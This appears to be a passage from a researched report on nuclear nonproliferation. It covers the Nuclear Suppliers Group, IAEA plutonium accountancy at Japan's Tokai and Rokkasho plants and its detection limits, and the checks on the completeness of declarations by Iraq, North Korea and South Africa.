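India is a single case, and most countries that have received nuclear help have not built a bomb, so political scientists have tried to measure the link between civilian help and weapons across many countries. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) uses a dataset of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. After accounting for other influences, such as military threats, Fuhrmann found that countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a weapon. The effect was strongest for countries that also faced security threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help trains people and lowers the expected cost of a bomb, which makes countries more tempted to try to build one.

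Matthew Kroenig used a much narrower definition of assistance in *Importing the Bomb* (2009). He counted only help with weapons themselves, transfers of significant amounts of weapon-grade material, and help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Soviet aid to China and French aid to Israel in the 1950s are examples. Countries that received this sensitive assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig later disputed Fuhrmann's broader conclusion, arguing that sensitive assistance mattered more than ordinary civilian cooperation.

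Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that the link between nuclear power programmes and weapons is weaker than most people assume. A power programme adds technical ability, but it also attracts scrutiny, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to discover. A country that relies on foreign fuel and reactors also has more to lose from sanctions.

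The three studies conflict less than they seem to, because signed agreements, reprocessing plants and power stations are very different kinds of help. In all three, some of the correlation may arise because governments that already want a weapon have good reason to seek nuclear assistance. Researchers can adjust for threats and rivalries but cannot observe intentions directly. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, too few to support precise estimates. The case against sensitive assistance is the strongest of these findings, because such assistance supplies fissile material or the means of making it, and obtaining that material is the hardest part of building a weapon. This supports the NSG's decision to treat enrichment and reprocessing more strictly than reactors.

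Evidence on competition between suppliers comes more from history than from statistics. Eliza Gheorghe argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that, unless suppliers act together, each additional one makes it easier for buyers to play them off against one another. She thinks great powers can restrain other suppliers, but less effectively when power is spread among several great powers and their rivalry is intense. The sales of the 1970s fit this account fairly well. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but both took part in the supplier talks in London, and most of the exporters they had to restrain were American allies. The theory suggests that restraint would be harder in a period when the United States, Russia and China are all major exporters and distrust one another.

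It is harder to establish whether the NSG's rules have themselves slowed any country, because nobody can observe the same programme without them. Acton judges that tighter controls after 1991 "almost certainly" helped to slow the secret programmes that came to light later. He also calls the controls' effectiveness limited and thinks that more complicated trade routes, with more middlemen, are reducing it. It seems right to credit the controls with delay. A refused order can set a determined government back by years, but it may then find another seller or learn to make the item itself. The networks that grew up around centrifuge technology made this easier.

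### A cartel of the advanced countries?

Many countries outside the NSG have complained that a club of exporters makes rules for everyone else. Those in the NPT had already accepted inspections in exchange for access to peaceful technology, and they did not expect a second set of conditions from a group that meets in private.

In the paper that the IAEA circulated, the NSG replies that it has no mechanism for limiting supply and that its members have refused listed goods to few NPT parties. It says almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Most NSG members import nuclear goods themselves and have to give the same assurances as anyone else. This is a fair answer to the charge that the group is a commercial cartel, though outsiders cannot check the figures on refusals because the members keep them confidential. It is a weaker answer to the complaint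 about who makes the rules, since the NSG concedes in the same paper that countries outside the group had no part in writing them.

The exception for India did more damage to the NSG's claim to apply one standard. In 2005 the United States and India announced plans for civilian nuclear trade, which the NSG's 1992 condition ruled out because India had weapons and many uninspected plants. After heavy American lobbying, the members agreed in September 2008 to allow sales to India's inspected civilian facilities. India promised to separate those facilities from its military ones, sign an Additional Protocol, follow the NSG's guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

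Supporters said the arrangement brought India closer to the rules, given that it was never going to give up its weapons. India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, including several that inspectors had not been able to visit before. Critics replied that imported fuel would let India keep more of its own uranium for weapons, and that India would get trade that other countries had earned by renouncing nuclear weapons. Both arguments have merit. The suppliers gained inspections at more reactors, but they gave up the principle that a country must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection before it can buy from them. India never let inspectors into Cirus, which it shut down in 2010.

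China's sales to Pakistan raised a different problem, because the other members never agreed to an exception. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it had already committed to building reactors at Chashma in Pakistan. It later agreed to supply more, and argued that earlier commitments covered the additional reactors at Chashma. The United States disputed this, and Acton counts two of China's agreements with Pakistan as violations of the guidelines. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), described the country's export controls as stringent. The reactors are also under IAEA safeguards, so the sales did not give Pakistan an uninspected source of plutonium. But they did show that a large supplier could ignore the 1992 condition and remain a member.

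China could argue that if the United States could obtain an exception for India, China was entitled to trade with Pakistan. India applied for full membership in 2016, and Pakistan applied within days. Neither country belongs to the NPT, which is one of the factors members are supposed to consider, and any member can block an application. India is still seeking support from individual members. The India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reports one such endorsement, during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

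### The group today

The NSG's 48 members include all five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises. Serbia joined most recently, in 2013. Israel, India and Pakistan have each declared that they follow the guidelines, but the NSG does not check such declarations.

The members' annual meeting in Cape Town in July 2025 marked the group's fiftieth anniversary and produced modest results. The members reaffirmed the guidelines and revised the dual-use entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand. According to slides from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), the new entry covers a different temperature range and adds helium. The *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, published by South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation (2025), names no country as a proliferation concern and reports only that governments "exchanged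 perspectives" on world politics. After their 2019 meeting, by contrast, the members had publicly called for North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons.

Because the group decides by consensus, it can make technical updates but is slow to make larger reforms. According to Acton, the members took more than seven years to agree on tighter rules for enrichment and reprocessing, which they adopted in 2011. Tropepi reported that in 2024 they finished a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practice without changing the relevant arrangements.

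The number of suppliers varies by technology. When Acton wrote, companies from only seven countries were selling power reactors on the world market: Canada, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Even fewer held the designs for commercial enrichment plants, and they had mostly refused to sell them. A handful of governments can still withhold these technologies if they agree to. But many more countries can make industrial components. By Acton's figures, more than twice as many states can make items on the dual-use list as belong to the NSG. Controls on those goods rely on officials and companies noticing a suspicious order among many legitimate ones.

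## Counting plutonium at Japan's reprocessing plants

Export controls can keep reprocessing plants out of countries that don't have them, but Japan already has two. The first opened in 1977 at Tokai, north of Tokyo, and construction of a much larger one began in 1993 at Rokkasho, near the northern tip of Japan's main island. The IAEA has to check that no plutonium goes missing from either. It relies chiefly on material accountancy, which means measuring the nuclear material that enters, leaves and stays at a site and checking that the amounts balance. This works very well for objects that inspectors can count, but at a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium in liquids and powders, ordinary measurement errors can exceed the amount needed for a bomb.

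### A year in the accounts

The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes the procedure, which starts before a plant opens. The government sends the IAEA a description of the plant's design, and the IAEA uses it to divide the plant into material balance areas. Each area is accounted for separately, so its boundaries must be drawn where all material crossing them can be measured, and the material inside must be measurable too. A reprocessing plant might have one area for receiving and dissolving used fuel, another for separating the plutonium and a third for storing it.

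The operator then keeps accounts for each area in grams of plutonium, recording every batch that arrives or leaves and any losses from radioactive decay. Plutonium-241, one of the isotopes in used fuel, decays into another element, americium, with a half-life of about 14 years. Adding receipts to the opening stock and subtracting shipments and known losses gives the book inventory, the amount that should be present. The operator passes these figures to a national authority, which reports them to the IAEA.

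The operator usually takes a physical inventory once a year. Staff clear as much material as they can out of the pipes and machines and measure everything in the area. IAEA inspectors come at the same time or shortly afterwards. They compare the plant's records with the government's reports, pick containers at random, weigh them, measure the radiation coming through their walls and send samples to a laboratory. They need their own measurements because falsified records can still balance, even if a container holds less than the records state.

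Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. A seal is a device, often with a loop of wire or optical fibre, that nobody can open without leaving evidence, and some seals record when they are opened. If the seal on a store is intact, inspectors can rely on their last measurement of the contents. They call this continuity of knowledge, which the IAEA later lost in Iran. A broken seal or failed camera does not prove that material was taken, but inspectors may have to measure the contents again.

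### Items and bulk material

In most reactors and fuel stores, the nuclear material stays inside fuel assemblies, which are bundles of sealed rods. Inspectors can count and identify the assemblies, and the count should match the records exactly, so one missing assembly is enough to start an investigation.

Inspectors also have to check that the assemblies are genuine, and they can do this by sampling. Take a storage pond with 500 used assemblies from a common type of power reactor. Two assemblies contain roughly one significant quantity of plutonium, so inspectors want to notice if someone has replaced two of them with dummies. The IAEA's formula for the number to test is:

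n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D the number of dummies, and β the acceptable chance of missing every dummy. Inspectors would have to test 342 assemblies for a 90% chance of testing at least one of the two dummies, and 147 for a 50% chance. By testing more assemblies, they can get as close to certainty as they like.

More effort can't give inspectors the same certainty at a reprocessing plant, because the plant handles its material in bulk. The operator cuts up the assemblies and dissolves the fuel in acid. Inspectors then have to sample, weigh and analyse solutions, and later powders, instead of counting items. Some plutonium sticks to the equipment and some leaves with the waste, and both are hard to measure. For a full balance, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2% at an enrichment plant, 0.5% at a plant that makes plutonium fuel, 1% at a plant that separates plutonium,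 4% for a store of scrap and 25% for a store of waste.

### How large a loss would show

When the physical inventory is complete, the operator compares it with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Rokkasho separated some plutonium in test runs, and CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, published the plant's plutonium balance for 2007. The plant started the year with 737 kg in its separation and storage areas, separated another 1,880 kg and shipped none. About 4 kg went to waste or radioactive decay, and 2,612 kg remained at the end of the year. That left about 1 kg unaccounted for. Such a small figure is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that no more was missing, because measurement errors can hide a real loss as easily as they can create an apparent one.

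The IAEA describes the likely size of such errors by a standard deviation, which it calculates for each balance by combining the uncertainties of all the measurements behind it. If nothing is missing, the MUF should fall within one standard deviation of zero about two-thirds of the time and within two about 95% of the time. Rokkasho could produce up to 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, according to Greenpeace's *Risks to soar with new Japanese nuclear plant* (2002). With an uncertainty of 1%, the standard deviation for a year would be 80 kg, ten times a significant quantity.

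Inspectors have to set the MUF threshold for an alarm high enough to avoid casting suspicion on honest operators, but low enough to catch real losses. Edwin Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) reports that the IAEA's advisers set guidelines in the 1970s of a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a real loss.

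To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors would set the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which is 132 kg at this plant. A real loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, since errors are as likely to lower the measured loss as to raise it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. The smallest loss that inspectors could expect to detect is therefore about 3.3 standard deviations, which is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

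| Plutonium missing over the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 264 kg | 33 | 95% |

If one significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg) were missing, the annual balance would be hardly more likely to trigger an alarm than if nothing were missing. To detect that loss with 95% confidence, the plant would need an overall uncertainty of about 0.03%, more than thirty times smaller than the IAEA expects.

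The 8 kg and the 1% measurement uncertainty match the IAEA's current glossary, though the uncertainty figure comes from operating experience in the 1970s. The false-alarm rate differs from the glossary's example of 1%, which would raise the detectable loss to about 318 kg. However, 8,000 kg is a high estimate of what Rokkasho will produce. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the same kind of calculation for the plant in 1990 and, by Lyman's account, arrived at 246 kg, which corresponds to about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year. These choices change the result by tens of kilograms but leave it far above 8 kg.

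The IAEA used to acknowledge the gap by setting a separate, looser target for each plant, based on what measurements there could realistically detect. By 1991 it had dropped these targets from its inspection criteria. Lyman notes that some people saw the change as a tightening of standards, but suggests that it may instead have concealed how poor the method was.

Conservation of mass makes plutonium countable in principle at any plant. The gap arises because the uncertainty in kilograms grows with the amount a plant handles, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. At a plant a tenth the size of Rokkasho, a 1% uncertainty would be only 8 kg.

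### The missing plutonium at Tokai

In January 2003 Japan's government disclosed that the Tokai plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than expected, as Dawn reported at the time. The shortfall was nearly 3% of the total, or about 25 significant quantities. Inspectors call this a shipper-receiver difference rather than a MUF in the strict sense, because the expected amount was an estimate of how much plutonium the used fuel contained when it arrived.

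The IAEA blamed inadequate measurement of the plutonium that had gone into waste, and said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any. It had known about the weakness for some time. According to the UN News article *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency and Japan had agreed in 1996 to take random samples of the highly radioactive liquid in the plant's waste tanks.

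In April the government cut the unexplained amount to 59 kg. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the science ministry put the original figure down to a computational error and ruled out any removal. Lyman gives the breakdown of the full 206 kg:

| Explanation | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| In the liquid waste | 106 |
| Decayed into americium | 29 |
| In the metal casings of the fuel | 12 |
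| Still unexplained | 59 |

Lyman doubts, with good reason, that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. If the 25% uncertainty that the IAEA expects for stored waste applied to the largest amount, 106 kg, the error on that item alone would be about 26 kg, or three significant quantities. The official explanation is plausible, and none of this is evidence of theft. But the accounts were not precise enough to rule out theft, so the conclusion that no plutonium had left the site had to rest partly on other safeguards and on trust in the operator.

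An earlier discrepancy at Tokai ended more conclusively, because the operator eventually retrieved the plutonium. It arose at a separate plant that made reactor fuel from plutonium powder. Soon after the plant started up in 1988, staff noticed an unusual amount of powder sticking to the equipment. By 1994 the accounts were about 69 kg short. WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), from an anti-nuclear group in Amsterdam, reported that the material had built up as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. A spokesman said the operator had never expected so much plutonium to remain stuck.

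The operator's instruments could measure the dust in place, but with an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was probably in the glove boxes, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It wanted the operator to cut the boxes open and recover the dust. Lyman reports that the operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the dispute public in 1994. The operator then spent $100 million on replacing the boxes, and announced in November 1996 that it had reduced the shortfall to less than 10 kg. Establishing that the plutonium had been in the boxes took more than two years after the dispute became public.

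### More frequent balances and more surveillance

Even an accurate annual balance could come too late. The IAEA's timeliness goal is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or HEU within one month. The goal is three months for plutonium still in used fuel and one year for LEU and natural uranium. The IAEA may allow more time in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

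One remedy is near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator keeps detailed running figures and the IAEA can draw up a balance much more often than once a year. Less plutonium passes through the plant between balances, so the same percentage error represents a smaller amount of plutonium.

| Time between balances | Plutonium processed (kg) | Standard deviation at 1% (kg) | Detectable loss in that period (kg) |
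|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 | 80 | 264 |
| Three months | 2,000 | 20 | 66 |
| One month | 667 | 6.7 | 22 |
| Ten days | 219 | 2.2 | 7 |

On these figures, a balance every ten days could detect the sudden loss of a single significant quantity. Real plants would do worse, partly because the operator cannot empty the pipes and tanks every ten days and has to estimate what is in them. The error in that estimate does not shrink when the balances are closer together. More frequent tests also produce more false alarms. With twelve monthly tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a plant from which nothing has been diverted has a 46% chance of at least one. Keeping the risk to 5% for the whole year means raising the alarm threshold, which increases the smallest detectable monthly loss from 22 kg to about 28 kg.

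Slow losses are harder to detect. If the errors in the monthly balances were independent, they would partly cancel out over a year, and inspectors could detect a total loss of about 76 kg. But some errors are systematic. For example, a badly calibrated instrument may read too high every month, and repeating the measurement does not correct this. If all the errors were systematic, the detectable loss over a year would still be 264 kg. Frequent balances are therefore much better at catching someone who takes plutonium quickly than someone who takes a little at a time.

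An accident in Britain tested near-real-time accountancy. In 2001 officials from British Nuclear Fuels and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, said the method was fully operational at the company's Thorp reprocessing plant. A pipe there later leaked about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing some 190 kg of plutonium. The first warning came in March 2005, when the company's safeguards department found an anomaly in the plutonium accounts, and staff confirmed the leak a month later. Accountancy did better than the plant's safety instruments, several of which were not working, but it took eight months to reveal the loss of about 24 significant quantities. Lyman calls the company's earlier claim a bluff, because its own review of the accident stated that the accounts were not designed to track material in anything like real time.

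Cameras, seals and radiation detectors at the exits can reveal the removal of an amount of plutonium far too small to show up in the annual balance, because they detect the movement itself rather than a small difference between two large amounts. Other instruments run without an inspector present and can send their data to the IAEA. These measures probably make a diversion from a plant like Rokkasho much riskier than the accountancy figures imply, though nobody can quantify that risk with the same confidence.

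The two kinds of safeguard are not fully independent, however. The IAEA notes that the last resort for resolving a problem with a seal or camera is to verify the material itself. This resolves the problem in a fuel store, but in a plant full of plutonium solution, inspectors would again face the measurement errors that the cameras were supposed to compensate for.

### Rokkasho in 2026

The calculation for Rokkasho is still a projection because the plant has not opened. In August 2024 its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), postponed completion for the 27th time, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). A major reason was a slow review of whether the plant could withstand earthquakes.

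The deadline for completing the Rokkasho plant is now the end of March 2027. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) quoted the governor of Aomori, where the plant is located, as saying in May that completion "will definitely be delayed" again, while the national government kept to the date. JNFL's regular progress report, *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026), said the company finished explaining its design rules to the regulator in June and expected to spend three or four more months preparing an amended application. In late July JNFL was still working on the supporting documents. *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a September Japan Times article republished by nuclear-news, found no clear path forward for the policy of reprocessing used fuel.

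Rokkasho would not produce plutonium immediately after completion, and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects none in the fiscal year that ends in March 2027. *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) summarises the operator's schedule, under which the plant would extract its first 0.6 tonnes between October 2027 and March 2028. In fiscal 2030 it would process 400 tonnes of fuel and extract 3.2 tonnes of plutonium. With the same 1% uncertainty, the detectable annual loss would then be about 106 kg, or 13 significant quantities. Nuclear Engineering International gives the plant's maximum capacity as 800 tonnes of fuel a year. At the same ratio of plutonium to fuel, that would yield 6.4 tonnes of plutonium a year, nearly as much as Tokai separated between 1977 and 2003. The detectable annual loss would be about 211 kg, or 26 significant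 quantities.

### Is the threshold right, and is the warning long enough?

Some critics think even these figures make the system look better than it is. Thomas Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and HEU are about eight times too large. If so, the threshold for plutonium should be about 1 kg, and a loss of 264 kg would be 264 significant quantities instead of 33.

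Cochran also objects to the timeliness goals. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn a reprocessing plant's product into weapon parts in one to three weeks, which is shorter than the one-month goal for separated plutonium. Even one month is too short for diplomacy, since IAEA staff would have to investigate and report to the agency's board, which would then have to go to the UN Security Council. Cochran adds that a shortage of money and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals require.

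Lyman thinks the IAEA should accept more false alarms in exchange for a better chance of detecting theft, as people accept strict checks at airports. This would achieve little at a large plant, because even with a false alarm in one year out of five, the smallest annual loss that inspectors could detect with 95% confidence would fall only from 264 kg to about 200 kg. More radically, he thinks governments should forbid such plants unless they can be highly confident of detecting every significant diversion in time.

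The usual reply is that accountancy is one layer among several. The IAEA (2014) told its board that accountancy would remain at the core of safeguards, but its inspectors also use surveillance, check that a plant's design matches what the government declared, and consider the state's nuclear activities as a whole, since accountancy cannot detect undeclared plants. The advisers who proposed the significant quantities and detection goals in 1977 meant them as guidelines for planning inspections and judging how well they worked, not as standards that every plant had to meet. A government tempted to cheat also could not know in advance whether measurement errors would hide a loss or exaggerate it, and a 26% chance of an alarm is a serious risk for a state whose plan depends on secrecy.

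This is a reasonable defence against the charge that a state could easily remove plutonium from Rokkasho unnoticed, but it does not answer the complaint that other governments would have too little time to respond. Even if a camera caught a diversion on the first day, they would have only weeks, because separated plutonium is already so close to being usable in a weapon. Keeping less separated plutonium, or leaving it in the used fuel, would give them more warning.

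The two sides disagree about where to set the significant quantity, but neither expects it to keep changing. A skilled weapons programme needs less plutonium than a novice, so the right figure depends partly on who is building the bomb, though physics limits how low that figure can go. Adopting Cochran's figure would give IAEA inspectors a much harder target, but the agency would not have to revise it every time technology improved.

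## Iraq, North Korea and South Africa: checking whether a declaration is complete

The accounts at Tokai and Rokkasho cover only plutonium that Japan has declared, so they could not reveal a secret plant. In the early 1990s IAEA officials began to separate the problem of checking declared material from that of finding undeclared material. A declaration is correct if the state has what it lists, and complete if it has left nothing out. Three cases in those years made completeness the harder and more urgent question. In Iraq, inspectors did not find a large enrichment programme until after a war. In North Korea, they found within months that the government had understated its plutonium production. In South Africa, they had to work out how much HEU a closed plant had made over some fifteen years.

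### Iraq: what the inspectors could see

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement that formally covered all its nuclear material, but inspectors went only to the places Iraq had declared. Several inspectors describe this in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews with former IAEA staff recorded by PNNL, an American national laboratory. Richard Hooper recalls that at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad with hundreds of buildings, inspectors could enter only four: two reactors, a store of fresh fuel and a very small fuel plant. After Israel bombed another reactor there in 1981, Iraq built an earth bank more than 30 metres high around the whole site, which also blocked the inspectors' view. Inspectors came twice a year, in April and November, so Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other work in between.

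Every part of Iraq's weapons programme began at Tuwaitha. The programme grew to include uranium extraction from phosphate, enrichment and a laboratory for developing the weapon, mostly at places the inspectors never visited. For years Iraq concealed most of an effort running from mine to bomb, although it had not produced a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. The American consultants of 1946 had thought such an effort would be too big to conceal.

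Jacques Baute, who later led the IAEA's work in Iraq, argues in the interviews that the IAEA was not chiefly to blame. Governments had assumed that states that signed the NPT would keep their word, and had designed inspections to check declared material. He concedes that open sources in the late 1980s contained clear signs of Iraq's interest in centrifuges, and that some governments knew more than they told the IAEA.

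Those signs would have exposed only part of the programme. Iraq's centrifuge project depended on foreign equipment, and its purchases left evidence. But Iraq was also enriching uranium by electromagnetic separation, one of the methods the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge. It built the equipment for this almost entirely at home, so export controls were of little use against the separation project. Baute thinks hardly anyone outside the core group of Iraqis working on the project knew about it.

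### How the Iraqi programme came to light

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which gave inspectors far more power than any safeguards agreement. They could go anywhere at any time, interview anyone and demand any document. Baute calls these "dream conditions" and doubts that a state would ever grant them unless forced to.

The first team arrived in mid-May and visited Tarmiya, an industrial site with an unusually large electricity supply. Their hosts told them it was a chemical plant with no nuclear purpose. In Vienna, a veteran of Oak Ridge sorted the team's photographs into two piles. He said one showed halls for enriching uranium to about 5%, and the other showed halls for enriching it further. During the second inspection, Iraqi soldiers fired shots as inspectors followed a truck leaving another site, but the inspectors photographed its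 load, which included a huge circular magnet for electromagnetic separation. In July, during the third inspection, Iraq admitted in a new declaration that Tarmiya was for enriching uranium.

The sixth inspection produced proof that Iraq had been working on a nuclear weapon. A human source had revealed where Iraq was temporarily hiding documents, and the tip reached the inspectors while the documents were still there. When the inspectors refused to leave without them, Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a car park.

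Working out the full extent of the programme took much longer. PNNL's interviews describe how inspectors recorded the serial number of each relevant machine and wrote to its manufacturer to ask what else it had sold to Iraq. If the company had supplied five machines and the inspectors had found one, they asked Iraq for the other four. Inspectors also learned from interviewing Iraqis. The world's best centrifuge specialists could not make sense of one Iraqi design. Iraq took two years to produce the man who understood it, and he cleared up the confusion in five minutes.

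In its first declaration, a single page, Iraq denied having any nuclear programme. By 1997 the declaration ran to several thousand pages, and the IAEA told the Security Council that it had a "coherent picture" of the programme, though it did not claim to know everything. That picture also helped inspectors judge whether Iraq had restarted the programme. In early 2003 they reported finding no evidence of a revival, and the Americans who searched Iraq after that year's invasion confirmed this. Inspectors with enough access can therefore reach a sound conclusion that a country has not revived its programme, though in Iraq they needed years of work and powers imposed after the 1991 Gulf War.

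### North Korea: how old was the plutonium?

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation at a building in Yongbyon that it called a radiochemical laboratory. IAEA officials who visited the building thought it was closer to a full reprocessing plant.

Inspectors asked to wipe surfaces inside the building with cloths, and North Korea agreed, although it had no duty to. The IAEA had only recently gained access, through its work in Iraq, to laboratories that could analyse the tiny particles on such cloths, and the North Koreans did not know how much this analysis could reveal.

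The analysts could date the plutonium by a process that also complicated the accounts at Tokai, the decay of plutonium-241 into americium-241. Used fuel contains both. Reprocessing removes the americium along with nearly everything else, so freshly separated plutonium has almost none. Americium then builds up again at a known rate, and the time in years since separation is:

t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R)

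Here 14.3 years is the half-life of plutonium-241, and R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241. There are about 5 americium atoms for every 100 of plutonium-241 after one year, about 10 after two years, and about 16 after three. Because only the ratio matters, a speck of dust can be as informative as a kilogram. The calculated age will be wrong if the chemists left some americium behind or if a sample mixes plutonium from different operations, so analysts compare many samples.

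Hooper says the particles from Yongbyon appeared to come from three separations, but North Korea had declared only one. The mix of plutonium isotopes was a second, independent clue. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of the heavier isotopes it contains, so plutonium from different batches of fuel usually has a different mix. The inspectors found traces of plutonium that matched none of the declared plutonium. The declared plutonium also did not match the plutonium in the waste, although both should have come from the same fuel.

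These results were strong evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but they did not show how much plutonium was missing. In a reprocessing building, 100 grams of plutonium can leave the same kinds of particles as 10 kilograms. American intelligence agencies thought in the 1990s that North Korea might have separated enough for one or two bombs. To determine the amount, the IAEA wanted to examine two sites that it believed held reprocessing waste.

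### From the refused inspection to the 2006 test

Safeguards agreements allow the IAEA to request a special inspection of a place the state has not declared. The IAEA had hardly ever used this power, because a request amounted to an accusation. In early 1993 Blix took the dispute to the IAEA's board, whose members are governments, and showed them American satellite images of a waste site that North Korea had since covered with earth and planted with trees. Inspectors recognised the layout because the Soviet Union had supplied Iraq with a similar site.

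The board supported the request, but North Korea refused it and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, explains that the IAEA cannot force a state to admit inspectors. It can only refer the matter to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. In May 1993 the Council only called on North Korea to comply. The next month North Korea suspended its withdrawal but still kept inspectors out of the waste sites.

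In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors take the measurements that could have revealed how much plutonium it had made earlier. Former US president Jimmy Carter then helped make possible a deal, the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium facilities under IAEA monitoring and the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors. North Korea could keep inspectors out of the disputed waste sites until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, and the project never reached that stage.

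The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, declared in January 2003 that it had left the NPT, and reprocessed the fuel it had unloaded in 1994. On 9 October 2006 it tested a nuclear explosive.

The IAEA had detected the false declaration about fourteen years before the test. Acton compares safeguards to a burglar alarm, and in this case the alarm worked. Other governments had time to act, but military action risked a war in Korea, and China was reluctant to support sanctions. The freeze did stop plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, but it left the original question unanswered and the unloaded fuel inside North Korea.

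IAEA inspectors have had no access to North Korea since 2009, so the agency relies on satellite images and open sources. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026), the IAEA reported in November that North Korea had finished the outside of another extension to its enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

### South Africa: reconstructing fifteen years of production

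South Africa's government, by contrast, wanted the inspectors to succeed. President F. W. de Klerk ordered an end to the nuclear weapons programme in late 1989. South Africa dismantled its weapons in secret, melted down their HEU and joined the NPT in July 1991. It declared several hundred kilograms of enriched uranium to the IAEA but did not mention the weapons. African states in particular wanted to be sure that it had kept no material back, and the IAEA's members asked Blix to verify that the declaration was complete.

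Most of the work concerned the Pilot Enrichment Plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, which had made HEU between 1978 and 1989. Inspectors could weigh the HEU that South Africa showed them, but they had to know how much the plant had produced. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep records for only five years, but many of the South African records went back to the mid-1970s, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1992).

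When inspectors first compared the uranium-235 that had entered the plant with the amount in its product and waste, they found an "apparent discrepancy". They found another at a second, larger enrichment plant. The IAEA thought that poor measurement might explain both. Managers had kept careful accounts of the valuable HEU but had tracked depleted uranium, the waste from enrichment, much less closely.

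The IAEA's 1992 report gave no size for either discrepancy, but a simplified example shows how large such errors can be. Suppose a plant makes 90% HEU from natural uranium and records 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste. For each kilogram of HEU, it processes about 219 kg of natural uranium, of which 218 kg becomes waste. The HEU contains 0.9 kg of uranium-235, and the records show another 0.65 kg in the waste. If the waste actually contained 0.25%, the records would overstate its uranium-235 by 0.11 kg, or 12% of the amount in the product. After the plant had produced 230 kg of HEU, the error would reach 25 kg, which is one significant quantity.

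The inspectors therefore needed a second method. Using operating records and hand calculators, Hooper reconstructed the plant's operating history and estimated how much HEU it could reasonably have made. He did not know how much South Africa had declared, so the official figure could not influence his estimate. The records showed when each part of the plant was running, what went in and what came out. For the years since 1980, they also included electricity consumption, which made extra production harder to hide because an enrichment plant uses more power the longer it runs.

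A government could in principle forge all this. South Africa would not let the originals leave the country but allowed the IAEA to take small samples. Forensic laboratories in several countries, including the FBI's, found that the ink and paper were the right age. Hooper had already come to trust the records because each record keeper had recognisable habits that would have been hard to fake over fifteen years.

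The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that in September 1993 the IAEA concluded that the amount of HEU the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. "Consistent" here means only that any difference was within the estimate's uncertainty. Inspectors were still checking the LEU at the time.

### Why South African cooperation mattered

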